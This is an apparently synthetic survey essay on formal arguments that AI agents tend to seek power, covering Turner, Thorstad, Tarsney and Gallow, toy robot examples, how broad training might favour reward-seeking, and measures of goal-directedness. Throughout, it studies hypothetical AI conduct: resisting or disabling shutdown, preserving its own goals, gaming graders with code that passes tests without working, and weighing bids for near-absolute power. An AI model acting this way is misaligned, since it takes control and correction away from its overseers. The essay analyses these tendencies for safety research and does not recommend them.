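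Thorstad therefore charges Turner and colleagues with shifting the premise. On Thorstad's reading, their results support the claim that an agent whose goals would disempower humanity will probably resist shutdown. This counters the objection that we could just switch such an agent off, but it doesn't explain why the agent would try to disempower anyone. Turner and colleagues did conjecture that optimal agents tend to gather resources at others' expense, and Thorstad considers two ways to argue for that conjecture from the theorems.

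An agent may need resources to keep its options open, but this doesn't show that it would disempower humanity. Doing so might close off options, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. The agent also might not value its options enough to cause a catastrophe to preserve them. Nor is it enough to show that the agent seeks power in Turner's sense, because that kind of power is only a good position from which to achieve one's goals. An agent might want such a position for a harmless goal, such as saving the whales.

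The charge is fair, but Thorstad's wording makes the shutdown result look narrower than it is. The theorem doesn't assume that the agent has a dangerous goal, so it covers a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If people kept trying to switch that robot off, resisting them might require power over them. Thorstad grants that the argument would work if agents saw disempowering humanity as necessary to avoid shutdown, but a robot that could roll out of reach wouldn't need to do that.

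### Tarsney's random agents

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to state what is true in Goal Pursuit without relying on rewards and discount rates. He uses a decision tree, which branches wherever the agent makes a choice or chance decides something, and ends in one of at least three final outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each of its choices. Each strategy produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome. $\mathcal{L}(t)$ is the set of all lotteries available to an agent at the start of tree $t$.

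The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function assigns a number to each final outcome. Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals by drawing this function at random from a distribution that meets three conditions. First, rearranging the utilities among the outcomes must leave their probability unchanged, the same symmetry that turns a count over orbits into a probability. Second, the distribution can't rule out any region of possible utility functions. Third, it must give zero probability to the agent valuing all outcomes equally.

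A ranking of positions can be classified by how this random agent chooses between a higher-ranked position and a lower-ranked one. The ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher, and absolutely convergent if it chooses the higher with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every distribution that meets the conditions.

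Tarsney compares four ways to define "more power".

| Definition | When one position has more power than another | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | It offers all the same lotteries and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | It extends the other's set of lotteries in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes | Strict |

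Inclusion is strictly convergent because extra lotteries never make an agent worse off, and some utility functions rank a new lottery above all the old ones. The result is weaker when one set of lotteries includes the other only after outcomes are relabelled. In Tarsney's example, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower two, so going down gives more power by permuted inclusion. But the agent goes up whenever it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, which is as likely as the opposite preference.

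These definitions cover several items on Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could perhaps get the same lottery by doing nothing, so the surviving agent's options include the destroyed agent's. An agent can ignore free information, so receiving it doesn't remove any lotteries. All-purpose resources might expand the set of lotteries available to an agent in every direction, although Tarsney admits that this idealises them. Real choices seldom satisfy inclusion or interiority, because most actions rule out some option that another action would have kept available.

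### One pair that power ranks and one that it doesn't

A delivery robot will end up in the kitchen, the office or the workshop. With a rough map, it reaches the room it picks 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. With a good map, the figures are 80% and 10%. Let $b$ be the utility of its favourite room and $\bar{u}$ the average utility of all three. The rough map then has an expected utility of $0.4b + 0.6\bar{u}$, and the good map $0.7b + 0.3\bar{u}$. The difference is

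$$0.3\,(b - \bar{u}),$$

which is positive unless the robot values all three rooms equally. The good map extends the robot's reach in every direction, so we can predict that the robot will choose it without knowing which room it likes.

The robot will also risk landing in the worst room to get the better map. If the rooms have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, the better map is worth 0.85 and the other 0.7, so the robot would accept up to about a 17% chance of landing there. This partly answers Gallow's complaint that some definitions make it trivial that power is useful. An extra ability is never a disadvantage if the agent gives up nothing for it, but the same is true of a useless object. Tarsney points out that interiority implies the stronger claim that an agent will run some risk to gain power.

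For the unranked pair, suppose the robot can have either a veto or a boost. The veto lets it rule out one room, after which a coin toss decides between the other two. The boost raises the chance of one room to 3/5 and leaves each of the others at 1/5. This is the three-outcome case of the example in Tarsney's proof.

| Robot | Utilities of the rooms | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
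| Hard to please | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| In between | 1, 1/3, 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

An easy-to-please robot mainly wants to avoid the one bad room, so it takes the veto, while a hard-to-please robot wants the best chance of reaching the one good room, so it takes the boost. Tarsney's conditions allow distributions in which almost every robot is easy to please and others in which almost every one is hard to please. So no ranking that places either option above the other can be even weakly convergent. Tarsney builds such a pair of options for any number of outcomes that is three or more, which proves that no convergent ranking can compare every pair of positions.

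Tarsney considers a measure that still gives every position a number. For each possible set of outcomes, it takes the highest probability that the agent could give that set, then averages these probabilities. The veto scores 0.69 and the boost 0.65, but a hard-to-please robot still takes the boost.

Formal power also assigns every position a number, but only because the user supplies a distribution over goals. If utilities are independent and uniform and only the final room counts, the veto has a power of 0.625 and the boost has 0.6. If all the robots are hard to please, the figures are 0.5 and 0.6, so the ranking reverses.

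Knowing more about the distribution makes prediction possible again. The veto is better whenever the middle room's utility is more than a third of the way from the worst room's to the best room's. With independent, uniform utilities, this happens two-thirds of the time.

### When near-absolute power is within reach

Predictions improve if one of the options is absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent can do better than its favourite outcome, so no expected-utility maximiser ranks anything above absolute power. Being able to go to any room without fail would be worth 1 to both kinds of robot. Both would give up the boost for it, and a hard-to-please robot would give up the veto too. An easy-to-please robot with the veto would have nothing to gain, because it already expects a utility of 1.

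Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive as absolute power, because a small change in an agent's lotteries changes its expected utility only slightly. Suppose the robot can reach its chosen room with probability 0.98 and ends up in each of the others with probability 0.01. This is worth 0.99 to the easy-to-please robot and 0.98 to the hard-to-please one. The easy-to-please robot would now rather keep its veto, by a margin of 0.01, but every other comparison has the same result as before.

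Risk matters more than these small shortfalls. If a failed bid for absolute power leaves the robot in its worst room, a hard-to-please robot with the boost will try only if its chance of success is above 60%. An easy-to-please robot with the boost needs 80%, and one with the veto never tries. Tarsney concludes that near-absolute power would tempt most agents, unless they expect to do very well without it or would have to give up too much to seek it. In a world of many rivals where nobody can get close to such power, convergence may be of little use for predicting what agents will do.

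This brings Tarsney's argument closer to Thorstad's third claim but doesn't establish it. Tarsney's kind of power, like Turner's, need not come at anyone else's expense. If friends ordering a pizza would each accept any suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. Power becomes partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way. Tarsney leaves open when an agent would gain by disempowering others, and doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will resemble random draws.

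### Gallow's random desires

Gallow also studies an expected-utility maximiser with random goals, but attaches desires to "worlds", which are complete ways that things could turn out. Gallow's main results are about "grand world" decisions, in which the worlds include what the agent chose, so no world can result from two different choices. Gallow argues that real choices are like this. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might prefer not to take time off to disempower humanity.

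Desires count as randomly sampled if each world has the same expected value, values above and below that average are equally likely, and the value of one world gives no information about the value of another. Under these conditions, an agent choosing between two acts is equally likely to prefer either one. This also holds for complete plans, if the agent picks a plan at the start and sticks to it.

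With three or more acts, however, the probabilities can differ. If all desires follow the same normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to

$$\lVert P_A\rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_W P_A(W)^2},$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability of world $W$ if the agent chooses act $A$. This quantity is 1 for an act with a certain result, 0.71 for a fair coin toss and 0.32 for a lottery over ten equally likely worlds. An average over many independent desires is seldom extremely good or bad, so an act that leaves more to chance is less likely to come out on top. Offered these three acts, the agent chooses the certain one about 39% of the time, the coin toss 34% and the lottery 27%. Gallow proves that, under random sampling, an agent with $n$ available acts chooses each one with probability at least $1/2^{n-1}$, which is 25% here.

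Gallow finds two more biases in sequences of choices. One is towards choices that lead to more choices, which resembles the tendency in Turner's theorems. Suppose there are ten prizes in all, and an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If its desires for the prizes are identically distributed, the first prize is the best a tenth of the time, so the agent waits with probability 9/10.

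The other bias is towards keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its present desires and then choose between $a$ and $b$, or change them in a way that guarantees it will choose $a$. Keeping them lets it choose the better of two worlds, while changing them leads to only one. If its desires for these three worlds are identically distributed, the agent keeps its present desires two-thirds of the time. Gallow expects the same mechanism to work in many other decisions, though not all. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the wider claim, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

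### Why Gallow doubts that power is among them

None of these three biases is a bias towards power in the ordinary sense. Greater intelligence or better technology might leave more to chance, because the agent can't foresee what it would do with them. Removing humanity might make the future more predictable, but the success of the attempt would depend on how people fought back. The agent might also face fewer choices without humanity, since other agents tend to force decisions on it.

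A bias towards having more choices can even work against survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Suppose the game lasts at most ten rounds. The agent then has eleven plans, from never pulling the trigger to pulling it ten times, and all but one begin with pulling it. If it is equally likely to follow each plan, as Gallow stipulates, its chance of surviving the game is only 47%, although taking the safe option at the start would guarantee survival.

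Gallow adds that an outcome can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. Someone who is asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

One reader of Gallow's 2023 draft objected that its models left out actions such as improving technology or gaining resources. The reader expected most agents with random goals to take such actions early and use the extra power later, if the environment was long and detailed enough. Gallow replied that there is a bias towards plans that begin by seeking power as a group, because there are more of them, but also a bias against them, because they leave more to chance. Gallow had no idea which bias would be stronger in the reader's example.

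The reader answered that comparing plans in pairs misses the point of instrumental convergence. An agent might be equally likely to prefer either of any two plans and still be very likely to start by improving its technology, if most of the best plans start that way. In the game with ten prizes, for example, the agent is as likely to prefer the first prize to the seventh as the reverse, yet it waits on the first day nine times out of ten.

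The reader also proposed a cleaner case, in which technology makes each of an agent's actions ten times as strong without changing how many actions it has. Whether the agent wants this technology depends on how its desires for different worlds are related. Suppose it can move an object one metre left or right by itself, or ten metres either way with a machine. If its desires for the four resulting worlds are independent and identically distributed, it uses the machine half the time. If it wants the object as far as possible in one direction, it always uses the machine. Other readers complained that Gallow's independence condition is unrealistic, because agents usually value similar worlds similarly. Without that similarity, the stronger machine has no advantage, so the argument that an agent would want technology needs this second complaint as well as the first.

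### Where Tarsney and Gallow agree and differ

Both assume that the agent has goals and pursues them rationally, and both find that we can predict it will tend to choose some kinds of option even if we know nothing about those goals. They also agree that this isn't enough to show that AI will cause a catastrophe. They differ mainly on what an agent can value and which goals are likely.

| | Tarsney | Gallow |
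|---|---|---|
| What the agent values | Final outcomes, which different choices can share | Whole worlds, which include the choice |
| How utilities are related | Only symmetry between outcomes | Independent, and symmetric about a common average |
| Chance of choosing the good map over the rough one | 100% | About 60% |

The last row applies Gallow's normal distribution to the two maps. The robot may now care about which map it used, so there are six worlds instead of three outcomes. The robot still tends to choose the good map, because it gives more control, but it might dislike the worlds in which it has that map. Survival also no longer includes everything that death offers, because doing nothing and being destroyed now lead to different worlds. Tarsney similarly allows that no goal is absolutely convergent if agents can care about their own actions, but concludes that an agent with unknown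 preferences is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it.

The assumptions about likely goals have the opposite effect, and Gallow's are stronger. They require good and bad surprises to be equally likely, which rules out a population of mostly easy-to-please agents. If we keep the three rooms as the only outcomes but draw utilities as Gallow does, the robot is at least as likely to choose the veto as the boost, whereas Tarsney's conditions do not settle this choice.

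Tarsney and Gallow disagree more about whether power in the real world resembles the good map than about rational choice. Tarsney thinks that resources might, at least roughly, while Gallow sees no general reason to expect them to leave less to chance. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne leave open how strong the argument is, and suggest strengthening it with assumptions about how people will treat AI systems. If people keep destroying and replacing the systems, take the products of their labour and frustrate most of their goals, the systems would have less to lose. If absolute power is worth 1 to an agent, a failed attempt to gain it is worth 0, and the agent's present prospects are worth 0.6, it needs a better than 60% chance of success before it will try. If such treatment cuts those prospects to 0.2, any chance above 20% is enough.

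## What follows for a system with broad ability and no standing goal

Tarsney's and Gallow's results depend on the agent having a goal, even if nobody knows which. But a system could have broad abilities and no goal of its own. A translation program is a modest example, since it can serve thousands of different requests but is idle between them.

One can model such a system as a map plus a default. The map sends each possible request to the policy the system would follow in response. The default is what the system does when nobody has asked for anything. If each request is a reward function, the map is the pol function from the definition of power for imperfect agents.

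### A robot that waits for requests

Here is a constructed example, with invented figures. In every episode, the cleaning robot starts in its dock and ends up in the kitchen, in the office or switched off. A request ranks these three places, and the robot goes to whichever comes first. People use the six possible orderings equally often, so two-thirds of requests put a room first and keep the robot on. But in 95% of episodes nobody makes a request, and the robot then powers down. The share of all episodes in which it avoids shutdown is

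$$0.05 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.95 \times 0 \approx 3.3\%.$$

The robot still scores as high at achieving goals as any agent starting from the dock could. If the values of the three places are independent and uniform, and only the final place counts, it averages 3/4 when someone makes a request. The default doesn't affect this score, because the average covers only requests.

| Default | Average value when asked | Episodes in which the robot avoids shutdown |
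|---|---|---|
| Power down | 3/4 | 3.3% |
| Go to a random place | 3/4 | 66.7% |
| Park in the office | 3/4 | 98.3% |

The last robot needn't have a goal either. An engineer may have chosen the office as a parking place.

No power-seeking theorem can distinguish these robots, because each theorem starts from a goal or parameter that is already set. One could try to avoid this problem by treating silence as another parameter setting. Under Turner and Tadepalli's definitions, the result then depends on which permutations one allows.

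Permuting the three places turns each ranking into another ranking but leaves silence unchanged, so silence is the only member of its orbit. On that orbit, the robot that powers down behaves like the chooser that always picks death. No permutation changes the robot's choice, so it isn't retargetable there and the theorem doesn't apply.

Alternatively, one could number the seven settings and allow any permutation of them. Four settings keep the robot on and three switch it off, so a suitable permutation exists and the theorem holds. Its conclusion, that at least as many settings favour staying on as switching off, is also true. But the robot switches off in 96.7% of episodes, because one of the three settings that switch it off applies 95% of the time.

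### Users will supply goals

Someone who expects trouble from capable systems can reply that people will give them goals, and the theorems will then apply within each task. This is correct, and the 3.3% comes entirely from such tasks. The figure would rise to 5% if every request named a room. It also depends on whether one counts episodes or time. If a requested task lasts twenty times as long as an idle episode, the robot spends about 34% of its time on tasks that keep it out of the off state.

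For requests, though, a log of what people ask for is better evidence than a theorem about most reward functions. Thorstad's doubt about permuted goals doesn't arise here, because people actually make these requests. Whoever runs the system can count how many would go better if the system avoided shutdown, and that share could be well above or below two-thirds.

Most requests end, whereas the reward functions in the theorems keep giving reward indefinitely. If someone wants the kitchen floor clean by five o'clock, the robot has nothing left to do for that request after five. Until then, an interruption would spoil the task, and Russell's coffee example shows that even a small errand can make disabling an off switch optimal. The robot has more to gain from disabling the switch when the errand is longer. If it has a 1% chance of being switched off at each step, the chance of interruption is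 about 10% for an errand of ten steps and about 63% for one of a hundred.

An open-ended request such as "Keep the building clean" applies every day and in every room, so it works much like a standing goal, even though somebody supplied it. A script that sends the same short request every morning has nearly the same effect. In these cases the argument keeps most of its force, even if the system would do nothing when left alone. A standing goal can therefore come from how people deploy a system, and they wouldn't find it by examining the system alone.

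### Hard tasks require subgoals

The next argument is that having broad ability already involves pursuing goals. To finish a long task, a system has to take steps that are useful only because of later steps. If it can do this for many tasks, it seems odd to deny that it pursues anything.

Mathematical results support part of this. Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that certain agents must contain a world model, meaning information from which one could estimate what each action leads to. The proof covers agents that observe the whole environment, don't act at random, and come within a fixed fraction of the best achievable chance of success on every goal in a rich family of multi-step tasks. Nayebi (2026), in *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, extends the idea to agents that act partly at random, see only part of their surroundings and do badly on some tasks,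 provided their average shortfall is small.

The proof turns predictions into bets. Suppose two corridors look identical, but what the robot saw earlier makes a locked door 90% likely in one and 10% likely in the other. The robot visits each equally often and earns 1 for correctly betting on whether the door is locked. If it remembers what it saw, it can win 90% of the time. If its memory is the same in both corridors, it must bet the same way in both, or randomize with the same odds, so it wins 50% of the time. A robot that falls less than 40 percentage points short of the best win rate must therefore keep some of the difference in its memory.

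An agent that does well on long tasks must keep predictive information, and Nayebi adds that it must also have memory and states that resemble beliefs. An agent can succeed at one-step tasks without a world model, as a thermostat does by comparing the temperature with a set point.

Nayebi's list does not include goals of the agent's own. The nearest item is an internal variable that persists from task to task, which Nayebi compares to fear. For example, an animal that has seen a predator may forage elsewhere and take a different route home, even after the predator is out of sight. The variable only needs to track a condition that changes which action is best for the current task, though it could make an agent avoid danger in all its tasks, which might look like a standing goal of survival.

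The method also can't show that an agent keeps distinctions its tasks never test. If every task begins with a request, the tasks don't test what the agent does without one. The cleaning robot may fetch the cupboard key every time someone asks for a clean floor, but that doesn't show whether it will collect keys when no one has asked for anything.

The argument is stronger when people judge a system on a stream of requests. Suppose training scores the robot on a full day's work, and the robot can do more tasks with a charged battery. Training will then favour charging between requests, and perhaps staying switched on in case another one arrives. These subgoals outlast any single task because training now rewards the whole day's work. In the earlier example, the robot earned nothing for being ready, so it could halt without lowering its score.

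### Training for breadth

Even if ability doesn't require a standing goal, the training that produces broad ability might also produce one. Developers have good reasons to train broadly. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Toshev, 2026) reports on 849 language models trained to use software tools. As training data grew, adding more varied tools and databases improved performance on new tasks more than adding more tasks did. The research organisation Epoch AI describes the leading laboratories as increasing both the scale of their reinforcement learning and the range of tasks in it.

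*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantitatively describes the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. Van der Weij and colleagues tested it on several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

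A toy calculation, much simpler than their framework, shows how this could happen. Suppose 1% of a system's attempts begin with reasoning about how someone will grade the result, and these attempts succeed 80% of the time. Other attempts succeed 60% of the time at first. Their success rate rises by two percentage points with each round of training in the same environment, as the system learns what works there, until it also reaches 80%. Each round multiplies the odds of grader-focused reasoning by the ratio of the two success rates. The developer can run 40 rounds and has to decide how many environments to spread them over.

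| Environments | Rounds in each | Final share of grader-focused attempts if the habit carries over fully | Final share if it doesn't carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4% | 4% |
| 4 | 10 | 81% | 4% |
| 20 | 2 | 99.8% | 2% |

In a single environment, local know-how catches up after ten rounds, and the general habit of thinking about the grader stops spreading. With twenty environments, local know-how never catches up, and the habit gains in every round if it carries over between environments. If it doesn't carry over, having more environments slightly reduces its share. So the prediction depends heavily on whether learning to think about the grader in one environment makes the system do so in the others.

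*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, studies a richer model of the same kind, in which the skill of reward-seeking also improves with practice. It defines a reward-seeker as a model that habitually reasons about wanting reward and acts on that reasoning across a range of environments. In its simulations, reward-seeking became more common as the environments became more diverse, assuming that it gave an advantage on average and carried over at least as well as direct skills did. The rarer the habit was at the start, the more diversity it needed to take over. The essay calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that improving direct skill at a task doesn't improve reward-seeking attempts at the same task. It also acknowledges that a system with no notion of reward could earn perfect rewards by memorising a table of good actions for every environment.

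The toy calculation is also limited because only the habit's name refers to graders. Replacing "reasoning about the grader" with "rereading the request" would leave every number in the table unchanged. A comment on *Physics of RL* makes a similar point about arithmetic, which is useful almost everywhere but isn't a form of reward-seeking. Breadth favours general strategies, and doing what the user asked is about as general as a strategy can be.

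Seeking reward and following requests earn the same reward wherever the grader judges correctly. Reward-seeking has an advantage in principle only when the grader accepts something the user wouldn't, such as a program that passes the tests without working, although it could also spread because it is easier to learn or was more common at the start. On this view, accurate grading matters as much as the number of environments.

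The evidence from trained models is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking*, a July 2026 paper by Apollo and OpenAI, found that later versions of OpenAI's o3 sided more with what they had learned about their grader's wishes. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. This shows that reinforcement learning of this general type doesn't always have the same result. It doesn't refute the prediction about breadth, since the two models and their training differ in many ways.

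Some habits of this kind do carry over to settings without an obvious grader. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that, when it entered alignment training, reasoned at great length in nearly any interaction about the real purpose of its environment. Its reasoning was often similar in ordinary chat. This is more relevant to defaults than a high score would be, because the pattern from training appeared unprompted. The habit is not a standing goal, since a model can reason about what a situation is for without trying to bring anything about.

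A reader of *Physics of RL* also objected that the essay conflated whether a system plans ahead with whether it treats the grading process as part of the world that it could change. A system that doesn't plan might tamper with its reward by accident, get reinforced for it, and tamper a little more each time, while one that does plan might treat the grading as fixed and look for loopholes in it. If so, a rise in reward-seeking would not by itself show that a system has the kind of foresight that makes avoiding shutdown attractive.

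### Following rules without planning

Ngo's hypothetical suggests the opposite. If networks learn rules easily but rarely learn to plan, the cleaning robot might follow learned rules about which door to take for each request and what to do about a wet floor or a closed door, without ever comparing possible futures.

Such a robot would still stay on for two-thirds of the requests in the constructed example, because those requests send it to a room. It would differ from a planner when something new got in its way. If a visitor reached for the off switch halfway through a task, a planner could work out that being switched off would leave the floor dirty, whereas the rule-follower would resist only if one of its rules covered the case.

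Some evidence counts against the hypothetical. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained agents in ForageWorld, a simulated landscape where an agent must explore, remember patches of food and survive. The agents used model-free methods, which don't give them an explicit model of the environment to plan with. They still developed structured exploration, memory for several features of each patch, and what the researchers call implicit planning for the future. Planning of some kind can therefore arise without anyone building it in, at least when a task requires it.

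*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) offers a reason why rule-followers might appear early in training and not last. Its theory predicts that deep reinforcement learning moves from simple policies that perform badly to complex ones that perform well, so a few crude rules would be an early stage. In a small gridworld, the agent improved in sudden steps, and a measure of complexity rose as its shortfall in reward dropped. But a complex policy could be a planner or a very long list of rules, and the theory doesn't specify which.

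Nayebi's result implies that a rule-follower that does well enough on suitable long tasks must retain information about what its actions lead to, which is much of what a planner needs. But it might use that information only to select the right rule. Ngo's hypothetical therefore looks doubtful if it means that networks can't easily learn to plan, and more plausible if it means that they may plan within a task but have no goal outside it.

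Rule-following isn't automatically safe, either. If training penalised every pause in the work, the robot might learn the rule "keep moving" and follow it even when nobody had asked for anything or someone was trying to switch it off. It would then avoid shutdown even though it had no goal that shutdown would block.

### Having power without seeking it

A system seeks power when it takes actions that lead to states with more formal power, but it can have power without seeking it, because formal power depends only on the state it is in and not on how it got there. If a company gives an office assistant program its administrator passwords, the program's formal power goes up at once, though the program has done nothing. It could hold those passwords for years and use them only when asked.

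Its power is then available to whoever makes the requests. Suppose someone cares where the cleaning robot ends up, and the value they place on each location is drawn uniformly, as before. Without access to the robot, they have to accept its default location, which is worth 1/2 on average. With access, they can send it to the location they like best, which is worth 3/4 on average. The robot's ability adds to the user's power by the same amount whether the user's intentions are good or bad.

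A system with no standing goal may be easier to misuse, because it has no aim that a harmful request could conflict with. It needs something else to make it refuse, such as a rule or a filter, and refusals lower its average score. Suppose the robot powers down whenever a request puts the office first, because the office contains the safe. Its average score then falls from 3/4 to 5/8.

The user can also supply the planning. A burglar could ask the robot for a floor plan on Monday, a key on Tuesday and an unlocked door on Wednesday. Each request is a short errand with a definite end, and the robot needn't know they are connected. The burglar has the standing goal, so testing the robot for goals of its own would find none.

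Misuse and power-seeking call for partly different precautions. Taking the office key away from the robot helps with both, since it reduces what the robot can do for anyone. Checking who is making a request helps mainly against misuse. Training the robot to accept shutdown removes one danger of power-seeking, but it stops the burglar only if someone notices and shuts the robot down in time.

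## Measuring whether a capable system pursues goals

A power-seeking theorem can predict a system's behavior only if the system chooses actions because they serve some goal. High scores on many tasks don't show that it does. In the lobby with three rooms, a robot that averages 5/8 may judge the rooms perfectly but serve the posted goal only half the time, or it may always try to serve the goal but judge the rooms badly. Researchers have proposed several measures of goal-directedness, and others have put language-model agents in situations where ignoring a shutdown request or taking extra resources would help with a task.

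### Dividing performance by ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". They compare what an agent achieves with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c^*}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}.$$

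Here $R$ is the total reward on the task, $\pi$ is the agent's actual policy, $\pi_0$ is a policy that acts at random, and $\pi_c^*$ is the best policy available to an agent with these abilities. A score of 1 means the agent fully uses its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

The robot that serves the goal half the time averages 5/8. It could average 3/4, and chance gives 1/2, so its score is $(5/8-1/2)/(3/4-1/2) = 0.5$. The robot with poor judgement also averages 5/8, but that is the best it can do, so its score is 1.

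| Robot in the lobby | Actual average | Average with full use of its ability | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves the goal half the time, otherwise ignores it | 5/8 | 3/4 | 0.5 |
| Always tries, but can't tell the top two rooms apart | 5/8 | 5/8 | 1 |
| Judges well, but always goes to the left room | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Judges well, but always picks the worst room | 1/4 | 3/4 | −1 |

The difficulty is estimating how well an agent would do on a whole task if it applied the same skill it shows on the parts. Everitt and colleagues split the task into subtasks, test the agent on each one separately, and use the results to simulate that performance.

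The tasks take place in Blocksworld, a simulated table with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. In the simplest task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but each reading has random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The matching subtask is to estimate the height of a single block. For each simulated run, the researchers add errors from that subtask to the true heights and pick the two blocks with the greatest resulting heights.

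In a second task, the model is given the heights of the blocks and must divide them into two towers as nearly equal in height as possible. In a third, it must also build the towers, while one action in five goes wrong at random and stray passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt. The last task combines all of these with measuring the blocks. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and subtask at each number of blocks, and 10,000 simulations for each comparison. They also tried reasoning models, but these often invented the environment's replies.

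Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the data can't rule out that they reached it. The most common failing was taking too few measurements. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and then continued without taking them. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, which is taller than any block could be.

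Everitt and colleagues found that the longer conversation didn't explain the drop in the models' performance. Ranked by score, the models kept roughly the same order across the four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly, but did no better than the others when they also had to choose the arrangement, which lowered their scores. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but didn't raise its performance to its estimated ability.

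The method assumes that a model tries harder on a small subtask than on a long task. If the lobby robot is just as half-hearted when asked to name the best room, a tester will put its ability at 5/8 and its goal-directedness at 1.

More importantly for the theorems, the method only tests pursuit of the goal in the prompt. The robot that always goes to the left room scores 0 whether being there is its goal or its wheel is jammed. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a model's training may have given it other aims, such as keeping answers short, that compete with careful measurement. A model could therefore score low because it is pursuing something else. Nor does a high score show that a system has a standing goal, since the robot that waits for requests could score 1 on every request and have no goal between them.

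### Predicting behaviour from a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. The paper's measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict the system's behaviour by assuming it has a goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

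One of their examples is a mouse that has cheese to its left or right, with equal probability. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The hypothesis is that getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it a utility of −1. Since the mouse may pursue the cheese imperfectly, the prediction comes from a Boltzmann-rational agent. The number $\beta$, the inverse of the agent's temperature, sets how reliably it chooses well, and one uses whichever value predicts the mouse best:

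$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\ln \pi_\beta(a\mid s) - \ln \tfrac{1}{k}\right].$$

Here $\pi_\beta(a\mid s)$ is the predicted probability of the action the mouse takes, and $k$ is the number of actions available. With $\beta = \ln 2$, the model gives the cheese a probability of 80%, and the average logarithm of its predictions is −0.50. A coin toss gets −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. MEG ranges from 0 for a mouse that moves at random to 0.69 for one that always finds the cheese. For a series of decisions, MEG is the sum of the differences.

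A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also has a MEG of 0.69, because $\beta$ can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. Unlike the Blocksworld score, MEG does not adjust for ability. A mouse with a poor sense of smell and a mouse that isn't very interested in cheese get the same score, such as 0.19, if they reach the cheese equally often.

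This version needs a known goal. If the goal is unknown, the tester searches a class of utility functions and keeps the one that predicts best. The tester must then decide what a utility function may depend on, which can help separate standing goals from goals that someone supplies. Suppose people ask the lobby robot for each room equally often.

| Robot | MEG if utility depends only on the room | MEG if utility can also depend on the request |
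|---|---|---|
| Goes to whichever room someone requests | 0 | 1.10 |
| Always goes to the left room | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Picks a room at random | 0 | 0 |

The obedient robot visits all three rooms equally often, so no fixed preference between rooms predicts its choices. If utility can depend on the request, the goal "be where they asked" predicts every move. The second robot looks goal-directed even without a request. But a robot with a jammed wheel would also score 1.10, so a tester would have to change the situation to tell the two apart, for example by blocking the left door to see whether the robot finds another way round. MacDermott and colleagues likewise suggest that interventions could help distinguish true goals from ones that merely fit the behaviour observed so far.

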